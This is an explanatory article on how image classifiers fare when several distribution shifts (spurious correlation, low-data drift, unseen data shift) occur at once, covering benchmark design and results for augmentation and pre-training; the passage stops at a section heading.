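# How machine learning models hold up when several distribution shifts occur at once

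## Kinds of distribution shift, and what it means for several to occur together

A distribution shift is a statistical difference between the data a machine learning model is trained on, called the source, and the data it is tested or used on, called the target. Models usually make more errors after such a shift. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) write the condition as P(X, Y | source) ≠ P(X, Y | target), where X is the input, such as a photograph, and Y is the label, the answer the model should give. Most research on robustness changes one property of the data at a time, but a model used in a new place usually faces several changes at once.

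One example comes from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes a test built from 203,029 photographs taken by 323 of these cameras, in which a model must assign each photograph to one of 182 classes, made up of animal species and "empty". A model trained on 243 of the cameras had a macro F1 score of 47.0 on new photographs from those cameras and 31.0 on photographs from 48 other cameras. (Macro F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives every class equal weight, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.) Accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. This suggests that performance dropped mostly on the rarer species, though the share of empty frames also varies between sets of cameras, which makes the scores harder to compare.

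The background, vegetation, light and camera angle all differ at the new cameras, as does the mix of animals. Each training camera also repeatedly photographs its own resident species against the same background, so a model can learn to recognise the place instead of the animal. Koh and colleagues suspect that this accounts for part of the drop. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) traces the same concern about backgrounds to earlier work by Beery, Van Horn and Perona.

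Accuracy can drop sharply when several shifts occur together. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) report in *WildIng* that a model with 84.77% accuracy on the African camera-trap images it had trained on reached only 16.17% on American ones, where background, lighting and species all differ. Several shifts can also occur at a single site. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 fixed cameras over time and found that both the backgrounds and the mix of species changed from one interval to the next. These scores don't show how much of the loss each change caused, and working that out first requires a way to describe the changes separately.

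### The attribute model

An attribute is a property of an input that can vary separately from the label: the background of a photograph, the colour of an object, the hospital that made a scan. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe every image by a finite list of attributes and put the label on the same list. The probability of meeting a particular image with particular attributes then splits into two factors:

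p(attributes, image) = p(attributes) × p(image | attributes)

The first factor is how often each combination of attributes occurs, and the second is what images with that combination look like. Wiles and colleagues assume that a distribution shift changes only the first. For example, red squares may be common in the source data and scarce in the target data, but a red square looks the same in both. This is a strong assumption, but it gives a model a chance of working on the target data, because anything it has learned about how squares look stays true after the shift.

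A domain is a set of data from one setting, such as one camera or one hospital. In the attribute model, the name of the setting is another attribute, so a domain needs no special treatment. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) uses the same convention.

The usual way to train a classifier, and the usual baseline in this field, is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It picks the model f with the smallest average error on the n source examples,

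(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where L is the penalty for giving the answer f(xᵢ) when the right label is yᵢ. The other attributes do not appear in this formula, and neither do the target data. A model can therefore have an excellent ERM score for reasons that stop holding elsewhere.

### Three shifts, worked on coloured shapes

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the possible shifts with dSprites, a synthetic dataset of simple figures. The label is the shape (square, ellipse or heart). The object is red, yellow or blue, and the background is orange, green or purple. Leaving aside size for now, which also varies, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, or cells. Suppose all 27 are equally common in the target data. From here on, p stands for probabilities in the source data and q for those in the target data.

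A **spurious correlation** ties an attribute to the label in the source data but not in the target data. For some label l and some attribute value v,

p(label = l | attribute = v) > p(label = l), while q(label = l | attribute = v) = q(label = l).

Wiles and colleagues' version also conditions on all the remaining attributes. Suppose every square in the source data is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. Then p(square | red) is 1, whereas p(square) is 1/3. Nine cells contain images, because each of the three pairings of shape and colour appears on three backgrounds. The ERM formula does not favour shape over colour, and a model that uses only colour gets every source image right but only a third of the target images.

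**Low-data drift** means that some attribute value is scarce in the source data and common in the target data:

p(attribute = v) ≪ q(attribute = v).

Suppose red objects make up 2% of the source images and are spread evenly over the shapes and backgrounds. All 27 cells now have images, but the nine red ones have very few. A model that fails on every red object loses two points of accuracy on the source data, which is easy to overlook, and 33 points on the target data.

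In an **unseen data shift** the value is missing from the source data altogether:

p(attribute = v) = 0 and q(attribute = v) > 0, with at least two other values present in the source data.

If no source image has a purple background, 18 cells have images and nine have none. The requirement that two or more values be present matters because source images with both orange and green backgrounds give a model some evidence that the background can change while the shape stays the same. There would be little reason to expect a model trained only on orange backgrounds, without that evidence, to cope with purple.

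An unseen data shift is the extreme case of low-data drift, and in practice there is no sharp boundary between them. Koh and colleagues point out that a domain can appear so rarely in the training set that the problem fits neither description cleanly.

Wiles and colleagues call these shifts the building blocks of more complex ones because, with one label and one other attribute, the first factor of the model is p(label | attribute) × p(attribute), and these shifts cover changes to both terms. A spurious correlation changes p(label | attribute), while low-data drift and unseen data shift change p(attribute). With more attributes, the number of possible combinations grows quickly, because each attribute can shift in its own way.

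### Two shifts at once

In their worked example, Jeon and colleagues tie shape to object colour, as before, and also remove the purple background. The table lists the backgrounds on which each pairing of shape and colour occurs in the source data.

| | Red object | Yellow object | Blue object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | orange, green | none | none |
| Ellipse | none | orange, green | none |
| Heart | none | none | orange, green |

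Six of the 27 cells have images. Of the 21 empty cells, three have a familiar pairing on a new background, such as a red square on purple, twelve have a new pairing on a familiar background, such as a blue square on green, and six have both a new pairing and a new background. If the target data cover all cells evenly, only 22% of target images come from cells the model trained on, and another 22% are new in both respects. A model that uses only colour would get one third of the target images right, the same as with the colour tie alone, so one shift can mask another.

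Jeon and colleagues define concurrent shifts as any set of two or more of the three types, each acting on a different attribute. There are four such sets. The table shows spurious correlation with unseen data shift. For spurious correlation with low-data drift, shape is still tied to colour, but purple backgrounds are rare instead of absent, so nine cells have images, three of them only a few. For low-data drift with unseen data shift, shape is not tied to colour, red objects are rare and purple backgrounds are absent, so 18 cells have images, six of them only a few. Combining all three types requires a third attribute besides the label, and adding size back raises the number of cells to 81. If shape is tied to colour, purple backgrounds are absent and big objects are rare, the source data cover 18 of the 81 cells, with only a few images in six of them.

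Real datasets are rarely labelled with the combination of shifts they contain. Jeon and colleagues classify the camera-trap data from *WILDS* as low-data drift plus unseen data shift, because some species have few images and the test cameras are new. If models also learn to associate animals with particular backgrounds, as is suspected, there is a spurious correlation too, and all three shifts are present. Most rare species are probably rare at the new cameras as well, so by the strict definition their frequency may hardly drift. Their scarcity in training still matters because the macro F1 score gives each species equal weight.

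*WILDS* also includes deliberate mixtures of shifts. In one of its datasets, models classify land use in satellite images. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. Both sets cover the same regions, but Africa has far fewer images than the Americas, and the score is a model's accuracy in the region where it does worst.

Datasets known for one kind of shift often contain others. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sorted twelve datasets by four kinds of shift: spurious correlation, attribute imbalance (low-data drift), class imbalance (the same thing when the scarce value is a label) and attribute generalisation (unseen data shift). Six of the twelve had more than one kind. Waterbirds, a standard test of spurious correlation, had three. Its largest combination of label and attribute has 3,498 training images and its smallest has 56.

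### What the definition leaves out

The definition of concurrent shifts does not cover the same type of shift on two attributes. If object colour and background were both correlated with shape, that would still count as a single type, since a set cannot contain the same element twice. Jeon and colleagues exclude this case deliberately because, they say, earlier work covers it well. The case does occur in practice. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a camera-trap benchmark from Japan, holds out one of three regions for testing, and because region and sensor type are correlated in its data, a new region also means a new sensor. The definition counts these two changes as one type of shift. Kaur and colleagues use a broader definition, in which the link between the label and the features that determine it must stay fixed, while any number of other attributes may change their relation to the label. The narrower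 definition is a choice about what to study, and "single shift" does not necessarily mean that only one thing about the data has changed.

Changes in how people assign labels fall outside the attribute model. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of sepsis, whose clinical definition moved from signs of inflammation (Sepsis-2) to signs of organ dysfunction (Sepsis-3). A patient with the same measurements can have sepsis under one definition but not the other. Because the new definition changes what "sepsis" looks like, it changes the second factor, p(image | attributes), which the model holds fixed. Wiles and colleagues study random labelling errors, but as a separate condition rather than as one of the shifts.

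Whether the second factor stays fixed also depends on which attributes are listed. Butler and colleagues describe an imaginary hospital where a sepsis model fails. Investigators reweight the training data to match the new patients, but this does not help because the cause is different monitoring equipment. If equipment is a listed attribute, this is an ordinary unseen data shift. Otherwise, patients with identical attributes produce different readings at the two sites, and the attribute model no longer describes the situation.

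The same article uses the term "joint shift", which is easy to confuse with a concurrent shift. A joint shift changes several parts of P(X, Y) together, such as both the inputs, P(X), and the answer that goes with a given input, P(Y | X). Butler and colleagues consider such shifts more common than not in healthcare. The coloured shapes are not an example, because every image shows its shape plainly and P(Y | X) therefore stays the same however many attributes shift. In the older vocabulary, even the two-shift example is just covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone. The attribute terms are useful because they distinguish between kinds of covariate shift.

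### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Another pair of terms comes from Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, and it is still in use: Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, build their tests for tabular data around it. Ye and colleagues look at features z that do not determine the label. **Diversity shift** comes from features that occur in only one of the two datasets. **Correlation shift** comes from features that occur in both but go with the labels differently. They put a number on each. For features with finitely many values, the formulas are:

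diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over all z with p(z) × q(z) = 0

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z) × q(z)) × d(z), over all z with p(z) × q(z) ≠ 0

Here d(z) is the sum of |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| over all labels y. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset. Both measures run from 0 to 1. Ye and colleagues assume that the labelling rule is the same in both datasets and that each label is equally common in both.

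In the coloured shapes example, the missing purple background gives a diversity shift of ½ × 1/3, or 1/6, and no correlation shift. The correlation between shape and colour gives a correlation shift of 2/3 and no diversity shift. So unseen data shift corresponds to diversity shift, and spurious correlation to correlation shift. Neither measure detects low-data drift. If red objects are rare in the source data but have the same mix of shapes as in the target data, both measures are zero, even though a model may do badly on a third of the target images.

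When the two shifts occur together, the diversity shift can lower the measured correlation shift. If we treat colour and background together as the feature z and apply both shifts, the diversity shift is still 1/6, but the correlation shift drops from 0.67 to about 0.54. Colour still predicts shape perfectly in the source data. The correlation shift drops because the purple images now occur in only one dataset and so no longer enter the correlation formula. A low correlation score on a dataset with many new features is therefore weak evidence that its spurious correlations are mild.

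### Terms for the remedies

The main remedies make up for gaps in the source data in different ways. Heuristic augmentation trains on copies of the images that have been randomly altered in ways a person has chosen, such as crops, rotations and colour changes. Random recolouring, for example, would fill some of the empty cells in the table above. Pre-training starts from a network already trained on a large general dataset instead of from random weights, as Koh and colleagues did for their camera-trap model. Domain generalisation methods aim to make a model work on domains that were not in its training data, often by making its internal representation of an image independent of the domain. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. In zero-shot inference, it classifies the target images without any training on the source data. CLIP, for instance,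 compares an image with a short text for each possible label and picks the closest match.

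## How tests with several shifts are built

To learn how combined shifts affect a model, researchers need to test the shifts both separately and together on comparable target data. Ordinary datasets rarely allow this, so some researchers select source images by their attributes, or alter the images, to control which shifts occur. Others use data from real cameras, satellites or hospitals, where several shifts already occur together but researchers can't remove one and keep the rest.

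### Choosing images by attribute

Jeon and colleagues start from five image datasets with labeled attributes. In each, the model has to predict one attribute, and three others can shift.

| Collection | Label | Attributes that can shift | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (drawn figures) | 3 shapes | object colour, background colour, size (3 values each) | 81 |
| Shapes3D (rendered solids) | 4 shapes | object colour, background colour, size (4 values each) | 256 |
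| SmallNORB (toys) | 5 kinds of toy | viewing direction, lighting, camera elevation (5 values each) | 625 |
| CelebA (faces) | male or female | black hair, smile, straight hair (yes or no) | 16 |
| DeepFashion (clothes) | dress or not | floral or solid pattern, long sleeves or none, chiffon or cotton | 16 |

The target data contain every combination equally often. The dSprites target set, for example, has 810 images, ten for each of the 81 combinations. An attribute that was correlated with the label in the source data does not help predict it in the target data, so plain accuracy is a reasonable score. Since the target data are balanced in every test, differences in accuracy between tests should come from the source data, though in Shapes3D and SmallNORB the amount of source data varies too.

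Each of the three types of shift can act on any of the three attributes, which gives nine single-shift cases per collection. There are three pairs of types and six ways to place each pair on the attributes, which gives 18 two-shift cases. In CelebA, for instance, tying hair colour to gender while smiles are rare is a different case from tying smiles to gender while black hair is rare. All three types together can be placed in six ways. The total is 33 cases per collection and 165 for the five collections. Three natural datasets from *WILDS* bring the number of source–target pairs to 168.

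The spurious correlations do not hold for 1% of the source images, which in dSprites is about 11 of 1,091. The earlier worked example had no such exceptions. They give a training method some evidence that shape, not colour, decides the label, if it can use them. The low-data drift also involves some correlation between colour and label. In Jeon and colleagues' illustration, red objects are rare and unevenly spread over the shapes, so colour carries some information about the label.

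In CelebA and DeepFashion, which contain real photographs, researchers can control only the labelled attributes. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a gender classifier trained on older women and younger men. Selecting people this way creates the intended correlation between age and gender but doesn't guarantee that skin tone, for example, stays balanced. This is much less of a concern in dSprites, where a program draws every figure.

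They compare 26 methods in seven families:

| Family | Methods | Shift the methods target |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNet101, ViT, MLP | none in particular |
| Heuristic augmentation | ImageNet-style crops, AugMix, RandAugment, AutoAugment | unseen data shift |
| De-biasing | UBNet, PnD, OccamNets | spurious correlation |
| Worst-case generalisation | GroupDRO, BPA | low-data drift |
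| Single domain generalisation | ADA, ME-ADA, SagNet, L2D | unseen data shift |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | IRM, CausIRL | all three |
| Zero-shot foundation models | CLIP, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3.5-vision, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | none in particular |

The first family consists of different networks trained in the ordinary way. De-biasing methods try to stop a model relying on shortcuts such as colour, and worst-case methods give more weight to groups of images the model does badly on. Three of the single-domain methods create new training images by adding adversarial noise or changing the style, while SagNet trains the network to ignore style. IRM and CausIRL penalise a model when what it has learned differs between parts of the source data. The foundation models date from 2021 to 2024, so they are several generations behind the best models of late 2026.

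Apart from the architecture comparison and the foundation models, every method uses the same small network, ResNet18. Jeon and colleagues run each controlled test with three random seeds and search over settings such as the learning rate, training more than 100,000 models in total. They choose the settings using 15% or 20% of the source data, which they hold back from training. This is consistent with the assumption that the target data is unseen, but under a spurious correlation, they are choosing settings on images where the shortcut still works.

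### Adding a second shift to a known test

Kaur and colleagues take datasets that researchers already use to test a single shift and add a second one. Their first test uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with two classes (digits 0–4 and 5–9 in the original coloured version). Each domain has its own rotation angle and its own link between colour and class.

| Domain | Rotation | Share of images whose colour matches the label |
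|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 15° | 90% |
| Second training domain | 60° | 80% |
| Test domain | 90° | 10% |

The rotation is an unseen data shift, and the colour is a spurious correlation. The two training domains differ in both the angle and the strength of the colour correlation, so the training data contain some evidence that neither is fixed.

A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that recognises every digit perfectly will agree with the recorded label only 75% of the time. Kaur and colleagues treat this figure as optimal. Colour matches the recorded label in 85% of training images on average, so a model scores better in training by using colour and ignoring shape. If the wrong labels were corrected, shape would predict the label perfectly and be a better clue than colour. A model that relies on colour would be only 10% accurate in the test domain.

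The 75% ceiling applies only to models that don't use colour. A model that reversed the colour link it had learned, predicting the opposite of what the colour suggests, could score 90%. The reversal in the test domain also makes this test harsher than the definition of spurious correlation requires. If colour and label were merely unrelated there, a model that used only colour would score 50%, the same as guessing.

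The second test, "lighting and azimuth", uses SmallNORB. Lighting is correlated with the kind of toy in the training domains (0.9 in one and 0.95 in the other) but not in the test domain, and the viewing direction differs between domains. Five percent of the labels are wrong. The domains also contain different individual toys, a difference not reflected in the test's name. Kaur and colleagues use this difference to explain why one version of their method does better than another.

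Kaur and colleagues build their third test from Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. They darken each training image with probability 0.5 and add drizzle to every test image. This exactly fits the definition of an unseen data shift, because the training images have two kinds of weather and the test images have a third. They score a model by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of bird type and background it handles worst.

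All three tests combine a spurious correlation with an unseen data shift. None deliberately adds low-data drift, though waterbirds on land are scarce in training. For the digits and the toys, Kaur and colleagues also test each shift alone, so readers can compare the separate losses with the joint loss. For the birds, they test the original dataset and the combination but not the weather alone, so this comparison is incomplete. They also differ from Jeon and colleagues in choosing settings with data that follow the test domain, which gives every method some access to the target.

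### Shifts that come with the data

One of the three natural datasets, iWildCam, is the camera-trap example described earlier, which combines new cameras, rare species and a suspected link between places and animals. Separating these effects would require the same species to appear in similar numbers at old and new cameras, which is hard to arrange because the number of images per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to the training and test sets at random, but the sets still differ in which species they contain. The labels are also somewhat noisy, because some ecologists gave every frame in a burst the same label, including frames taken after the animal had left.

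The satellite dataset, fMoW, covers 62 categories of building and land use. It comes closest to a design with separable shifts because every image has both a year and a region. The later test years are an unseen data shift, and the shortage of training images from Africa and Oceania acts as low-data drift. Another test set comes from the training years, so a researcher can compare each region before and after the change in time. But the dataset has no version in which Africa is well covered, and time may not have the same effect everywhere, since building may change faster in one region than another. The cause of the shortage is also unclear, though Koh and colleagues suggest biased sampling, a lack of infrastructure to photograph, or both.

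Camelyon17 consists of small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the model must decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals, ten from each. Three hospitals supply the training data, and a fourth supplies the data for choosing settings. The test data come from the fifth, which Koh and colleagues picked because its patches look the most distinctive. Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so the balance of the two classes does not shift. Earlier work suggests that differences in staining are the main source of variation. Patients can also differ between hospitals in age, severity of illness and cancer subtype, and with only ten slides per hospital, those effects are very hard to separate from the effect of staining. Jeon and colleagues do not assign this dataset a particular combination of shifts and write only of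 "various unexpected" shifts.

One partial remedy is to add a known shift to the natural ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) does this with iWildCam. The paper is about conformal prediction, in which a model returns a set of possible labels and a stated chance that the set contains the right one. It compares results under the ordinary change of cameras with results under the same change plus randomly altered class frequencies. The difference shows the effect of adding the altered frequencies to the camera change, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the various changes that come with a new camera.

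### Making shifts without attribute labels

Attribute labels are expensive, and most datasets have few of them. Jeon and colleagues try two substitutes on CelebA. The first uses three image corruptions as attributes: impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels), snow and an elastic distortion. Each is either present or absent, so a researcher can, for example, correlate snow with gender or make noisy images rare. This takes little work and can be done with any image collection. But they point out that augmentation methods also train models on altered images, which may be similar to the shift being tested. A good score for augmentation on such a test would therefore be weak evidence that it helps with a new hospital or camera.

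Their second substitute uses DINOv2, a network trained without human labels to represent images as numerical features. They group the CelebA images into six clusters based on these features. Clusters 3 and 6 become the target data, and four different pairs of the remaining clusters become source data. This guarantees that the target images differ from the source images in some way that DINOv2 detects, but nobody knows what each cluster represents. A cluster might combine hair, lighting and pose, so holding it out could shift all three at once. The shifts therefore can't be counted or tested one at a time.

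Re-splitting an existing corpus gives the held-out part a meaning. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, use about 45,000 driving scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, where a model must predict how road users will move. They first compute a description of each scene and then hold out the scenes at one end of the range. They do this in three ways:

- They count the road users that human annotators judged irrelevant to the self-driving car, hold out the 15% of scenes with the most, and delete those road users from the held-out scenes.
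- They hold out the 15% of scenes with the highest score for safety relevance.
- They convert each road map into a graph, group the graphs into ten clusters, and hold out the clusters that stand most clearly apart.

A random split of the same scenes serves as the control. Only the first version needs human labels.

Navarro and colleagues argue that the shift they induce is the only variation, because the data format and quality stay fixed. This seems too strong. The held-out maps are mostly long, straight roads with few crossings, so the manoeuvres change along with the maps. The first version makes two changes, selecting crowded scenes and deleting road users from them. However, they do check that the number of relevant road users stays similar across the sets.

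Each version also shifts only one thing by design, and combining the shifts would be difficult. Of all the scenes in the held-out sets for irrelevant road users and for safety relevance, only 1% are in both, compared with about 8% if the two properties were unrelated. That leaves roughly 130 scenes out of 45,000 that are extreme in both respects, which is very little target data. Real corpora often lack the combinations needed to test concurrent shifts, whereas a program that draws coloured shapes can generate as many as needed.

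### Control against realism

Simulated data allow the most control. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) uses engineering simulations, such as hot rolling of metal and the design of electric motors, in which a few input parameters determine the results. It creates source and target data by dividing up the range of one dominant parameter, and in an extra test it shifts two parameters. It grades the shifts easy, medium and hard, but these grades are not on a common scale across tasks. It also measures how far the simulation results differ between the source and target data, and by that measure the hard shift for electric motors (0.42) is smaller than the easy shift for any of the other three tasks (0.62 or more). Two shifts in one dataset can likewise be milder than a single shift in another, so the number of shifts is a poor guide to difficulty across datasets.

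The balanced target data in Jeon and colleagues' tests are also a simplification. Real target data have their own frequencies and correlations, and some combinations may rarely occur. Accuracy on a balanced set gives those combinations the same weight as common ones, so it is useful for finding weaknesses but does not predict the error rate at any particular site.

Koh and colleagues also object more broadly to artificial shifts. Recolouring digits, or training on cartoons and testing on photographs, isolates a change cleanly, but such shifts may not resemble any that occur in real use, and robustness to them need not transfer. They extend the objection to re-splitting, because a split of real photographs can still be unrealistic. The objection is weaker when the question is, for example, whether the losses from two shifts add up, because answering it requires turning each shift on and off,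 which none of the three natural datasets allows.

Natural benchmarks are also biased, toward shifts that hurt performance. Koh and colleagues included a dataset in *WILDS* only if its shift caused a substantial drop in performance, and they list several real shifts that did not, including one across locations in driving images. The average drop on *WILDS* therefore probably overstates what a model loses in a typical new setting.

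## The view that broad augmentation and pre-training are the best general defence

People deploying a model in a new setting often don't know which shifts it will meet. Heuristic augmentation and pre-training are attractive mainly because they can be used anyway, without attribute labels, data from several domains or a diagnosis of what has changed. Jeon and colleagues conclude that both are highly effective under single and concurrent shifts, and that augmentation does better overall than algorithms designed for robustness. Earlier work supports this view. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) found that larger models and augmented images can improve robustness to real shifts, on new datasets with changes of image style, location and camera operation. Wiles and colleagues found large gains from augmentation and pre-training in many of their tests.

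Augmentation also requires little extra computation. On the camera-trap data, it lengthened each pass through the training images by about 7% to 27%, and it adds no computation once the model is trained.

### What the four augmentation methods do to an image

All four methods apply a new random alteration to an image each time it appears in training and keep its label the same, so the model rarely sees exactly the same picture twice.

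**ImageNet-style augmentation** cuts a random rectangle out of an image and enlarges it to full size. It is named after ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Wiles and colleagues' version also randomly changes the colours. Jeon and colleagues allow rectangles as small as 8% of the image in their controlled tests and 30% on natural data. Cropping changes where an object appears and how large it looks, but a small crop can miss the object entirely.

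**AugMix** blends several altered copies of an image. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, give these steps:

1. Draw between one and three simple operations, such as a rotation or a reduction in the number of shades, and apply them one after another.
2. Repeat this until there are three altered copies.
3. Average the copies pixel by pixel, with random weights.
4. Blend the result with the original image, again with a random weight.

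A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable, and the blending limits this damage. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the operations for colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness because these overlapped with the corruptions in their test. They also added a term to the training loss that penalises the model when its predictions differ between the original image and two altered versions of it. Wiles and colleagues tested AugMix without this term.

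**RandAugment** (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) is simpler. It picks N operations at random, with equal probability, from a set of 14 that includes rotating, shearing, changing the brightness and doing nothing, and applies them all at the same strength M. Jeon and colleagues use three operations at strength 5 on the controlled data and two at strength 9 on the natural data, which allows 14³ = 2,744 different sequences in the first case and 14² = 196 in the second.

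AutoAugment uses similar operations, but a computer search decides how to combine them. The search produces a set of short recipes that specify each operation's strength and its probability of being applied, and the method picks one recipe at random for each image. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) explains that the search runs on part of the training data with a simpler network, on the assumption that the result will also suit the full task. Cubuk and colleagues dispute this assumption because, in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the best strength increased with network size and the number of training images. Jeon and colleagues apply recipes found on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to source sets that often have only one or two hundred images, so the recipes may be too strong for them.

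### Why altered images could help with several shifts at once

Jeon and colleagues argue that augmentation helps because it widens the range of inputs a model trains on, so a new image is more likely to resemble one it has seen. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, where each shape has its own colour and purple backgrounds are missing, only 6 of the 27 combinations have images. Randomly recolouring the objects would raise this to 18, and recolouring the backgrounds too would cover all 27.

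Augmentation can also break correlations. Suppose colour and shape agree in 99% of the source images, as in Jeon and colleagues' tests, and an augmentation gives 80% of the images a new object colour, chosen from the three with equal chances. Among the recoloured images, colour and shape agree a third of the time. Overall, the agreement is

0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 33.3% ≈ 46%,

against 33% by chance. Before recolouring, a model that used only colour was right on 99% of the training images and one that used shape was right on all of them, so ordinary training had only one point of accuracy to gain from learning shape. Now it has 54. In the dSprites source set of 1,091 images, the number of images that contradict the shortcut goes from about 11 to about 584.

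The same recolouring also helps with low-data drift. If only 2% of the objects are red, it raises their share to about 27%. The best argument for broad augmentation under concurrent shifts is that one operation can weaken a correlation and fill in rare and missing values, without anyone needing to know which of these problems the data has.

The argument assumes that augmentation can change the attribute without changing the label. Recolouring does this for coloured shapes. But the attributes in the CelebA tests include smiles and straight hair, and cropping, rotating or changing the colours of a photo cannot add a smile.

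### Results on the controlled data

The table gives Jeon and colleagues' average accuracies in percent. The controlled columns average over all the study's shifts and all five controlled datasets, and the natural columns average over iWildCam, fMoW and Camelyon17. ResNet18 and ResNet50 are smaller and larger versions of the same kind of network, trained here without augmentation.

| | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pre-trained | Natural, from scratch | Natural, pre-trained |
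|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ResNet50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| ImageNet-style | 69.3 | 80.6 | 48.8 | 66.5 |
| AugMix | 69.0 | 83.2 | 52.0 | 68.1 |
| RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |
| AutoAugment | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| Average of the four augmentations | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |

On the controlled data, augmentation adds 7.4 points to a ResNet18 trained from scratch. Pre-training on ImageNet adds 19.1 points and roughly halves the error rate. Once the network is pre-trained, augmentation adds only 2.2 points on average, so their benefits seem to overlap. Jeon and colleagues point out that ImageNet-style cropping is an exception and slightly lowers the pre-trained score. Augmentation still has a higher average than any family of specialised algorithms, with or without pre-training.

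Only some of these gains are gains in robustness. The controlled source sets contain just 49 to 1,600 images, while a ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so a network trained from scratch can easily memorise them. Augmentation also raised accuracy when the source data were as balanced as the target data and there was no shift. Jeon and colleagues count this in its favour, which is fair from a user's point of view, but it means that some of the 7.4 points would have appeared without any shift, and the averages don't show how many.

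How the gain depends on the amount of data is also unclear. Jeon and colleagues repeated the Shapes3D and CelebA tests at three dataset sizes and found a similar overall trend, though their largest CelebA set had only 340 faces. Cubuk and colleagues saw larger gains from augmentation on smaller training sets (3.0 points against 1.5 in one comparison). Wiles and colleagues found that heuristic augmentation did poorly as they reduced the data, while pre-training held up. The case for pre-training is therefore stronger than the case for augmentation when there is very little data.

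### Natural data and the choice of baseline

The case for augmentation is much weaker on the natural datasets. When trained from scratch, the four methods average 51.2%, below the 53.9% of a plain ResNet18. After pre-training they average 68.3%, 6.7 points better than ResNet18 but only 0.5 points better than ResNet50. Jeon and colleagues describe the natural results as consistent with the controlled ones, but for augmentation that depends on whether ResNet18 or ResNet50 is the right baseline.

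The paper's description of its controlled tests names ResNet18 as the network behind every algorithm, but the four augmentation methods almost certainly used ResNet50 on iWildCam. Each needed 11,640 MiB of graphics memory there, the same as ResNet50 and more than three times the 3,274 MiB that ResNet18 needed. Augmentation alters an image before it reaches the network, so it shouldn't add that much memory.

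There are no memory figures for the other two natural datasets, fMoW and Camelyon17. On fMoW, the accuracies suggest the same answer. The pre-trained ResNet18 scored 41.1% and the ResNet50 49.8%, and AugMix, RandAugment and AutoAugment all scored within half a point of the ResNet50. The Camelyon17 accuracies don't indicate which network was used. Switching networks between synthetic and natural data would not be unusual, since Wiles and colleagues also used ResNet18 for synthetic images and ResNet50 for Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

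If ResNet50 is the right baseline throughout, about 6.1 of the 6.7 points come from the larger network and 0.5 from augmentation. That is well inside the margin of ±1.5 points that the paper gives for ResNet50. The apparent harm from scratch also shrinks, from 2.7 points to 1.4. The controlled comparison is not affected. Taking the natural datasets one at a time, with the average of the four augmentations beside ResNet50, gives:

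| | ResNet50, from scratch | Augmentation, from scratch | ResNet50, pre-trained | Augmentation, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 53.4 | 49.8 | 66.8 | 66.3 |
| fMoW | 28.6 | 29.7 | 49.8 | 49.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 86.8 | 89.4 |

After pre-training, the average gain comes entirely from Camelyon17. AutoAugment does beat ResNet50 on all three datasets, by 3.4, 0.4 and 3.8 points, but choosing it as the best of four methods after seeing the test scores exaggerates its advantage.

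Pre-training does much better, adding 15.2 points to ResNet50 and 7.7 to ResNet18 on the natural data. Jeon and colleagues trained 20 methods on each of the three datasets with and without pre-training, and the pre-trained version scored higher in 59 of the 60 cases.

Wiles and colleagues had less success with pre-training, which gave large gains on synthetic images but did not help consistently on iWildCam or Camelyon17. One possible reason is that Jeon and colleagues stop training after at most 10,000 steps, whereas Wiles and colleagues allow up to 200,000 on these two datasets. A network that starts from random weights needs longer to learn, so a short limit could make pre-training look better than it is. Such training details can matter more than the choice of augmentation. The plain pre-trained model that Koh and colleagues trained for *WILDS* reached 71.6% on unfamiliar cameras, higher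 than any of the augmentation runs on iWildCam.

### When an alteration imitates a real change

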